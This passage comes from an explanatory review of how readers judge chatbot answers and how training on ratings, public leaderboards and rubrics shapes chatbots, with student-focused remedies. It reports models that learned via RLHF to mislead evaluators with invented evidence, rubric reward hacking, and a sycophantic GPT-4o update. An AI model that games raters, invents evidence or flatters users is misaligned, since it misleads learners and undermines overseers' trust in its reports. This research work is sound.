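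A student makes an error about correctness only if she is misled into a judgement that doesn't match the facts. She may reasonably give the Corn Laws answer five stars because it is clear, but she is wrong if she concludes from its clarity that Peel's remark is genuine. Her taste can also lead her to make a testable prediction, such as the mark an essay will get. Jones gave a D to ChatGPT's essay on Douglass, which seemed authoritative to his students.

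## What do people go by when they do not check?

People who don't check an answer go mostly by its presentation: how long it is, how confident it sounds, and whether it shows its working or has citations. A chatbot's wrong answers usually have these features too, so presentation doesn't help much in telling right answers from wrong ones. A contradiction within an answer is a better warning, but many wrong answers contain none.

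A cue is informative only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a cue should change a reader's mind:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with it)

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are right, and 98% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones are fluent. Knowing that an answer is fluent then raises the chance that it is right from 90% to about 90.3%. A reader whose confidence rises much more than that because an answer is fluent is giving fluency too much weight.

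### Length and confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most direct test of length and wording, with 301 participants. Some answered multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, and others judged answers to trivia questions on topics such as history, science and sport. The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance). The other 179 read explanations that the researchers had varied.

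The researchers had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer, and give a long explanation, a short one or none. Each answer therefore had nine versions, and each participant saw one of them. The median length of GPT-3.5's explanations was 115 words for the long ones and 34 for the short ones.

Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at judging them. Their AUC was 0.54 for answers with long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps they assumed that anyone who can write a lot about a question must know the subject.

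Participants were also much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". That would be sensible with a careful person, but the researchers had varied the wording without regard to accuracy. The instruction to vary the wording also changed some of the arguments. In a question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5's long "not sure" version suggested that the carts might move in different directions. Some readers may have reacted to the weaker argument rather than the opening words.

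Matching the wording to p, the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer, made readers' judgements better. The researchers chose two thresholds and applied this rule:

- "not sure" if p is at or below the lower threshold
- "somewhat sure" if p is between the two
- "sure" if p is above the upper threshold

The researchers reused existing ratings, keeping only those where a participant had happened to see the version that the rule would have chosen. In these ratings, confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Readers were already paying attention to the wording, and the rule made it informative about whether an answer was right.

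However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but not which answer was right. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Ordinary chatbots don't match their wording to their accuracy this well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models rarely hedged, or reported an average confidence of 94% whether their explanations were good or bad. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) finds that models also use expressions of certainty inconsistently, so answers containing the same phrase may have very different error rates.

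Confident wording can also make readers less critical of the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* by Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), 800 people each read one AI explanation of why the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable or unacceptable. The wording ranged from "perhaps" to "without doubt", and the researchers had put errors into many of the explanations. The odds that a reader reported an error were about 0.61 times as high with confident wording as with neutral wording. If half of readers would report an error under neutral wording, about 38% would report it under confident wording. Readers' stated trust hardly changed, so a survey about trust would have missed this effect.

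In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions about public affairs. Some answers had coloured highlighting showing how certain the model was about particular passages. The highlighting lowered trust even when it marked some passages as highly certain, perhaps because it reminded readers that the answer could be wrong.

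Newer studies suggest that the effect of length depends on how much it varies. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) finds that length alone did not reliably improve people's accuracy, which depended mainly on whether the explanation was correct. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), longer answers were no more persuasive, but the main difference in length between versions was 21 words, compared with about 80 between GPT-3.5's long and short explanations. The researchers also did not vary length separately from content.

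In ordinary use, longer answers may be slightly more likely to be right. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) compares ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with people's answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. ChatGPT's answers to popular questions were right 55% of the time and wordy 84% of the time, compared with 42% and 72% for unpopular questions. ChatGPT may write more, and more accurately, on topics that people have often written about. But these figures compare groups of questions, so they don't show that the longer of two answers to the same question is more likely to be right.

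### Fluent language and polish

A person who can explain inflation clearly usually knows something about it, so fluency is a reasonable cue with human authors, but not with language models. One participant in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* worried that doctors might trust ChatGPT implicitly because its responses "always seem very compelling".

Programmers gave similar reasons for missing errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, 12 participants compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time, but 77% of the ChatGPT answers they did prefer were wrong. They also failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time, although they could run the code and all tested at least some of it. Seven of the 12 attributed their mistakes to ChatGPT's comprehensive, readable solutions and explanations that seemed insightful.

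The 77% is the share of preferred ChatGPT answers that were wrong, not the share of wrong answers that people preferred. If about 77% of all the ChatGPT answers in the comparison were wrong, participants were no more likely to prefer a wrong ChatGPT answer than a correct one. On average they rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.2, so ChatGPT's style did not usually persuade them.

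The evidence on fluency is weaker than the evidence on length, because these studies did not vary fluency on its own. Readability did not predict persuasion in *Personalized to Persuade*, but it changed along with other features of the answers. The Göttingen physics students, at least, could tell good writing from good physics on a familiar question. A better test would give readers clear and clumsy versions of the same right and wrong answers.

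Polished documents may also discourage questions. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced something such as a document, a piece of code or an app. Users in these conversations gave more direction at the start. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but less likely to do three things that might expose a mistake:

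| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced a document, code or similar |
|---|---|
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

These differences are small, and polish may not be the cause. Anthropic points out that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, and that users may test the result elsewhere. A programmer can check Claude's code by running it, without writing anything in the conversation. A student can't test a formatted essay that way, so testing outside the conversation is a less likely explanation for essays.

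### Visible working

Seeing a chatbot's working persuades people of wrong answers as well as right ones, although working should be a better cue than length or polish because it gives the reader more claims to judge. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people recruited online to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge, and half were false. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw the claim with an explanation by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, which judged about 78% of the claims correctly.

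| Claims judged correctly | All claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

ChatGPT's explanations helped people overall because it was usually right. They would have done slightly better by always believing it, which would have made them right 78% of the time. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than chance, and worse than people with no help. Participants often said that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted ChatGPT.

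A more accurate chatbot would make reading explanations look even better. If it were right 95% of the time and people kept the same habits, they would judge 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. But those reading explanations would still believe 65% of its errors. Explanations were also quicker, taking one minute per claim compared with two and a half for passages. With only 16 people in each group, these figures are approximate.

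The group with no help saw no verdict from ChatGPT, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did separate them. Their 308 American participants answered yes-or-no questions after seeing an AI's answer, either alone or with an explanation, links to sources or both:

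| Participants who agreed with the AI | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations made people rely on AI predictions more, but much of the increase came when the predictions were wrong, so people's decisions became no more accurate.

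Some newer models also show the long intermediate text they produce before answering. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with high school graduates and difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. There were five groups of 25 people, who judged four right and four wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

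| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that displayed reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are right. With about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones per group, differences of less than about 14 points could easily be chance, so the figures for wrong answers don't show that any format was better or worse than the answer alone. Still, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

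Participants put too much weight on whether the reasoning had helped them understand, which was at best weak evidence that the answer was right. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't. But the published figures imply that about 55% of the answers in the first group were right, compared with 44% in the second.

Contradictions in an explanation can help people notice that an answer is wrong. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers that Kim and colleagues used, three contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. According to one, more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself.

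A student who reads an answer carefully and finds no contradiction learns much less about whether it is right. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a quarter of its wrong answers but none of its right ones contain a contradiction, then its answers without a contradiction are right about 92% of the time. That is only slightly more often than its answers overall.

Readers also find it harder to notice something missing than something false. Park and colleagues asked readers whether an explanation contained an error. Readers reported one in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations. The Göttingen students had the same trouble with the paper scraps. When Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models, missing steps were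 the most common error.

### Citations

Readers who see a citation but don't open it are going by appearance, though they can open it to find out whether it supports the claim. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a GPT-4-based chatbot ten questions of their own. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, some of which were random links taken from other people's questions.

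Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the links were random, though they trusted answers with relevant links more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They looked at the citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. That figure overstates how often they checked, because it includes moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, which doesn't show whether the page supports the answer.

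In Li and Aral's experiment, valid and invalid references raised trust equally. In the other study, random links did worse than relevant ones, perhaps because an address about a different subject looks out of place. An invented reference on the right subject does not stand out in this way.

Good sources can still improve people's judgement. Kim and colleagues provided links that were real and relevant. When the AI gave no explanation, these links reduced agreement with its wrong answers from 78% to 68%. Participants clicked on a link in only about 28% of these cases, so if the whole reduction came from clicking, agreement must have fallen by about 36 percentage points where they clicked. This is plausible, because 45 participants wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

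In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. Students said that citations would overcome their reluctance to trust AI over human experts. Trusting AI more because of citations would be reasonable if they followed the links, but the other experiments suggest that most people don't.

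### What the reader already believes, and the name on the answer

People accept an answer more readily when it fits what they already think. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. (They don't, because echidnas lay eggs too.) On such questions, the wrong answer is usually the one people expect. When participants saw answers with no explanation or sources, they agreed with 78% of the wrong ones and 67% of the right ones.

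In the study by Park and colleagues, readers who agreed with a moral verdict also tended to trust the AI (a correlation of 0.82), and those who trusted it more were less likely to report an error (−0.45). The researchers suggest that agreement makes readers less critical. But finding a contradiction could also have given readers a good reason to disagree, because they looked for errors before giving their opinion of the verdict.

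A chatbot's agreement with a student's own guess is stronger evidence when the student knows more. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and a student's guesses are right 80% of the time, independently of the chatbot's. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 9 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 36 to 1, or about 97%. If a common misconception means the student is right only 40% of the time, the odds are 6 to 1, or about 86%, so agreement should make her less confident than the chatbot's 90% accuracy alone would. A student with a misconception rarely knows she has one, so she is unlikely to notice that agreement is a less reliable cue for her.

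Whether an answer is labelled as AI-generated also affects trust. Li and Aral showed people identical information as either AI-generated or traditional search results, and the participants trusted it less when they believed AI had produced it. The experiment did not compare one chatbot's name with another's.

A chatbot's name can be a fair guide to its average accuracy, and so to which chatbot to ask. But it can't show students which of that chatbot's answers are wrong, because the name is the same on all of them. Students who distrust the label may still use AI. Pal and colleagues interviewed graduate students who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but asked AI more often, because it was always available and they didn't fear being judged.

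### From a proof to a poem

None of these results compares a cue's effect in mathematics with its effect in history or literature, so the table and much of what follows are inference.

| Kind of answer | What may make it look right | What may reveal an error | What a reader may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Symbols, full working, words such as "clearly" | A step that conflicts with an earlier one | A missing case or an unjustified step |
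| Calculation | Neat working, a precise result | An impossible size, sign or unit | A wrong method applied consistently |
| Historical narrative | Fluency, names, quotations, citations | Events in an impossible order | An invented detail or an omitted cause |
| Literary reading | Fluency, quotations, agreement with the reader | A claim that conflicts with the plot | A passage that undermines the reading |

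A proof shows all its working, but this helps only a reader who can follow each step. A well-known false proof that 1 equals 2 starts by assuming that a = b and later divides both sides by a − b. Every line looks like ordinary algebra, but a − b is zero, and dividing by zero is not allowed. The word "clearly" could do particular harm in a proof, because writers often use it where they have left out a step, and readers in the moral experiment noticed missing steps less than other kinds of error.

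A calculation is sometimes easier for a novice to test. If a chatbot gave 41/36 as the answer to the dice question, a student could reject it without knowing how to solve the problem, because no probability is greater than 1. But 7/18 would look as plausible as the correct answer, 5/18. A student might notice the mistake if two steps in the working were inconsistent, much as a few girls in the multiplication workshop noticed something odd in ChatGPT's working. The working would not reveal the mistake if the chatbot had miscounted the rolls once and done everything else correctly.

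A wrong date in a historical narrative often contradicts nothing else in it, and specific names and figures may make an invented account look well researched. Citations therefore matter more in history than in a short calculation. They can help readers find errors, but they can also mislead readers who only notice that they are there.

The effect of citations may also vary within non-technical subjects. Li and Aral found that references clearly raised trust in answers about inflation policy, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but had no clear effect for six other topics, including gun control and immigration. Perhaps people already had firmer opinions on those. But this pattern could also arise by chance, so it is weak evidence that the effect differs between topics.

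In literature, whether a student already agrees with the answer may matter most. Of these experiments, the moral scenarios are the most like interpreting literature, because people can reasonably disagree about the verdict. In those scenarios, trust was closely tied to agreement. A student who already thinks Macbeth is numb with grief may accept any fluent essay that says so. She could easily look up the essay's quotations in the play, but that would confirm only that Macbeth speaks the words, not that the essay interprets them correctly.

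## What happens when such ratings are used to rank and train chatbots?

Training a chatbot on people's ratings can make its wrong answers more convincing without making more of its answers right. Developers can largely avoid this where a program can mark the answers, as in mathematics and coding. No program can mark an interpretation of history or literature in the same way, so training in those subjects probably depends more on human impressions, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

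### From a preference to a habit

Ratings shape a chatbot in three steps. First, people compare two answers to the same question and choose one. Next, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, because people can't read every answer a chatbot writes during training. Developers then have the chatbot write many answers and adjust it to make those with high predicted ratings more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several such signals, including whether answers are correct and safe and whether users like them.

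Suppose a chatbot answers the Corn Laws question in two ways, each half of the time. One answer is polished and includes the invented quotation from Peel, and the other is plainer and accurate. The raters don't check, and 60% of them prefer the polished one. A reward model usually scores answers so that the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other, here ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41. If ratings are the only signal, training in its standard form then changes the odds of getting the polished answer like this:

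odds after training = odds before × (0.6 ÷ 0.4)ᵏ

The number k is larger when developers let the chatbot move further from its original behaviour.

| k | Answers with the invented quotation |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

If 60% of raters prefer an answer with an invented quotation to an accurate one, training on their ratings can produce a chatbot that almost always invents the quotation. If 60% had preferred the accurate answer, the same training would have nearly eliminated the invented quotation. A reward model that has learned that people like quotations will also give high scores to quotations in answers that nobody has rated.

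### A reading task and a programming task

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training affects human evaluators. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story or article and argued for its choice. In a programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The models were Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, small models from 2023 that are now far out of date.

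For the reading task, the researchers trained one version on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public rating site, and another on people's evaluations of similar answers and arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they imitated such ratings by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this method because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly tried a few simple tests.

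Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the chatbot before or after the training.

| | Reading, trained on public votes | Reading, trained on task ratings | Programming |
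|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in answers that were correct | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained on task ratings, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of its reading answers, which is worse than flipping a coin. They had the passages, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had only three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument, much like a student who hasn't read the book.

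The training also removed some warning signs. Before training, some arguments started in favor of one answer and ended in favor of the other. Afterwards, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more plausible. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators thought of.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, they gave more correct answers and false acceptances rose much less, so the problem was what the training rewarded.

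The programming evaluators were misled even though they could run the code. The experiment can't show which kind of subject is more vulnerable, because the evaluators, time limits and rewards all differed. The reading questions also had fixed answers, so they did not test how people judge interpretations.

### What wins votes on public rating sites

On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the same kind of formula that reward models use. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran the site, added length and formatting to the formula to estimate how much they affected the votes. Length had a much larger effect than headings, lists or bold type.

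Two other sites have published similar estimates. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 public votes on chatbots that search the web. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 102 researchers voted on answers about the research literature in their fields. The table converts the estimates into the share of votes an answer would win if it had one standard deviation more of a given feature than an otherwise equal rival.

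| Share of votes won by an answer with more of the feature | Chatbot Arena (public) | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56% | 58% | 54% |
| Citations | – | 55% | 51% |
| Citations that support the claim | – | 57% | 54% |
| Citations that don't support the claim | – | 57% | 46% |

Public voters rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, while researchers penalised the irrelevant ones. Extra length helped less when Search Arena's visitors were looking up a fact, raising an answer's share of votes to about 54%. Length may therefore help an answer less when a student asks for a date than when she asks for an explanation.

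These effects are small in any one vote, but they add up because a model tends to write in the same style every time. After LMSYS adjusted its rankings for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places.

Large differences in length matter more than small ones. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The users, 89% of whom had a college degree, also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because the wait suggested careful thought.

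LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may also win because they are better, so adjusting for length can hide a real advantage. But style can also outweigh accuracy, as in *Style Over Substance* (2025), where evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

A public ranking gives companies a reason to train for votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena. The Decoder (2025) quotes Chatbot Arena's statement that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and reports that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. According to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, the ordinary version ranked 32nd.

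In July 2026, the site's operator, now called Arena, compared votes with the factual accuracy of models' answers. AI search agents checked more than two million claims from the answers and judged 87% of those in ordinary conversations to be true. Models that won more votes were only slightly more accurate, and most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted for more. Answers contained about five checkable claims on average. At 87% accuracy, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster, so the true share is likely lower.

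### Agreement and warmth

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

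Ratings also misled OpenAI about whether to release the update. A small group of users had tried and liked it, and the company's usual tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. An over-agreeable chatbot is especially bad for students with a misconception, because they will take its agreement as confirmation.

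Training chatbots to sound friendly can also reduce their accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot answers in a warmer style, changing the content as little as possible, and trained GPT-4o and four smaller models to imitate them. On questions with known answers, the warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The increase was 4.9 points on trivia and 8.6 on medical questions. When users added a false belief to the question, the warm versions' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals'.

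Three of the models also learned a cold, concise style from the same conversations. Their accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so retraining by itself probably didn't cause the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a mathematics test. All but the smallest also did about as well on a test of broad knowledge that includes history, so the mathematics result doesn't show that mathematics is safer than other subjects.

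Ibrahim and colleagues made their models warmer by training them to imitate warm answers, not by training them on ratings. But voters do reward warmth. In a 2025 analysis, Arena found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Training models to win votes may therefore make them warmer and introduce some of the errors that come with warmth.

### Expert raters and automatic marking

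The researchers who rated answers on SciArena were less influenced by length and citation counts than the public was on other sites, and they noticed when a citation didn't support a claim. Expertise may not be the only reason they were less influenced. SciArena removed most formatting, and if its answers varied less in length, one standard deviation would be fewer words than on the other sites, which could make the effect of length look smaller.

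When two experts judged the same pair of chatbot answers, they agreed 78% of the time in the humanities and social sciences, 82% in natural science and engineering, and 87% in healthcare. With 100 pairs per field, the gap between 78% and 82% could easily be chance. Experts' impressions in non-technical subjects are therefore far from arbitrary, although two experts can agree and both be wrong. In literature, developers' choice of raters also matters, because trained and general readers often prefer different prose.

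In mathematics and coding, developers can instead reward an answer for matching a known solution or passing a set of tests, so a confident tone earns no reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this method as working well where there is a true answer to compare with. This fits what Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded correct answers.

But automatic marking depends on the quality of the tests. The model whose programs misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators was trained with automatic marking, but on just two easy tests. A program that marks only the final result would also accept the physics answer that named the right cylinder for the wrong reason. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes work that adds written criteria to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning.

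### Training against written criteria

Written criteria can also extend this kind of training to subjects without a single right answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. An answer's reward then depended on which criteria it met. For a question on the Corn Laws, an essential criterion might be to explain why Peel changed his mind, and a pitfall might be to quote him without a source.

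Chatbots can learn to satisfy the criteria they are rated on without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI judges preferred a trained model to its original version when they used the criteria, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without them. The criteria rewarded completeness more directly than they penalised wordiness, irrelevance or drift from the facts. The trained model's answers resemble those on international politics that one lecturer called rich but shallow.

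*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar problem in medicine. The score added up points for each criterion, so a model could miss the most important decision and compensate with advice nobody had asked for. After training, its answers covered more of the criteria but were less appropriate than before when judged by doctors' separate criteria. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when an answer met all of them recovered a third of the loss. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template.

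Human impressions can also shape the criteria that AI judges apply. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write criteria and another to apply them, and rewards both for predicting which of two answers people preferred. If those people liked an answer for its length, this training can reward the models for favouring length too. AI judges are also an uncertain substitute for experts. The best one that Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, agreed with the researchers' choices only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

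Non-technical subjects therefore do seem to depend more on impressions, but mainly when the answer involves interpretation. Arena's agents can check when Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, but they skip opinions, and about a quarter of the ordinary comparisons contained no claim they could check. Arena also found that models were most accurate in mathematics and least accurate on legal and government questions. Automatic marking may partly explain this, but the differences were slight and the questions may not have been equally hard. The experiments with written criteria mostly concern medicine and science, so there is little direct evidence for history or literature. A criterion can require an answer to explain why most of Peel's party voted against him, but a person, or a model that imitates one, still has to judge whether the explanation is good.

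## What helps students judge answers more accurately?

Warning students that a chatbot may be wrong does little to help them tell which answers are wrong. Practice at judging answers looks more promising, though the evidence comes mainly from one school. Students can also catch many errors with a check suited to the subject. A remedy helps students tell right answers from wrong ones only if it increases how often they reject wrong answers more than how often they reject right ones, and many studies measure only one of the two.

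### Warnings and other changes to the chatbot

Li and colleagues found that learners reported few of the errors planted in a statistics chatbot, then tested two changes to such a chatbot's answers in a 2026 study. One of them, shortening the answers, helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, perhaps because a gap in reasoning is easier to see in less text. Learners didn't turn to other sources more often, so they probably noticed these errors by reading. Shorter answers may not help with a wrong date or formula, because such errors involve no fallacy.

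The second change was to express uncertainty in every answer. Learners then adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Readers can't tell which answers to doubt from a phrase that appears in all of them, but they can if the wording matches the model's confidence. Li and colleagues recommend making the expressions of uncertainty more credible and keeping learners engaged with the material if they stop using the chatbot.

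*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a warning inside a chatbot's answers in a Canadian university course on databases in spring 2024. The 199 students answered a difficult multiple-choice question, in which several options could be right, and could then revise their answers with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For about half of them, the tutor ended its messages with a reminder to check its accuracy. The tutor often gave poor advice on this question. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

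Students who saw the warning lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). They also changed slightly fewer options, an average of 1.04 compared with 1.26. If changing fewer options were the warning's only effect, they would have lost about 0.12 marks. The smaller loss suggests that they also chose better which advice to follow, but the results are too uncertain to confirm this. Because so much of the advice was poor, the experiment can't show whether the warning would have discouraged students from following good advice.

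Before using the tutor, some of the students also read its full instructions. Compared with students who read an unrelated text, they gained less confidence and were less likely to copy the question straight into the chat, but their marks were no better. Several students asked for references to the course material instead, which would at least make checking easier.

A warning can change what students do without helping them find errors. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a study of 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo, who practised simultaneous equations in autumn 2025 with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Twelve pupils in each class read that Maddox could make mistakes, and the rest read only that they should pay attention to his messages.

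The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. Both groups made about the same number of mistakes and took about the same time. The researchers wrote all of Maddox's hints in advance and included no errors, so the pupils had no errors to detect. Asking Maddox for another hint also isn't a way of checking the first, because both come from the same source. The group's current project, Saarland University's *Fallible AI tutoring*, varies how accurate a chatbot is and how confident it sounds, which could show whether doubt leads learners to monitor its answers more closely.

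Telling people to be sceptical may make their judgement worse. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, gave people simulated AI advice on classifying images and made the advice less accurate partway through. They told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. According to TRR 318, the research programme behind the study, the instructions did not improve these participants' performance and tended to worsen it.

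### Lessons about AI's mistakes

A short lesson can have the same problem. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes an October 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school to read one of two texts. One briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, showed examples of its errors and gave advice on using it. The pupils then saw GPT-4o's answers to eight mathematics puzzles, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

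| | Brief introduction | Lesson on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Average of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The lesson made pupils more suspicious of right answers. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong ones, but that difference could easily be chance. On the measure in the last row, where guessing gives 50%, pupils who had read the lesson did slightly worse. There were too few pupils to conclude that the lesson harmed their judgement, but there is no sign that it helped.

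Thinking for longer didn't clearly help either. Pupils who spent more time on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who spent more time on the right answers rejected more of them (0.35). After rejecting a wrong answer, pupils chose the correct one from four options in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), when guessing would give 25%.

A longer workshop that included practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. Those 76 learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

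Two days later, all 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

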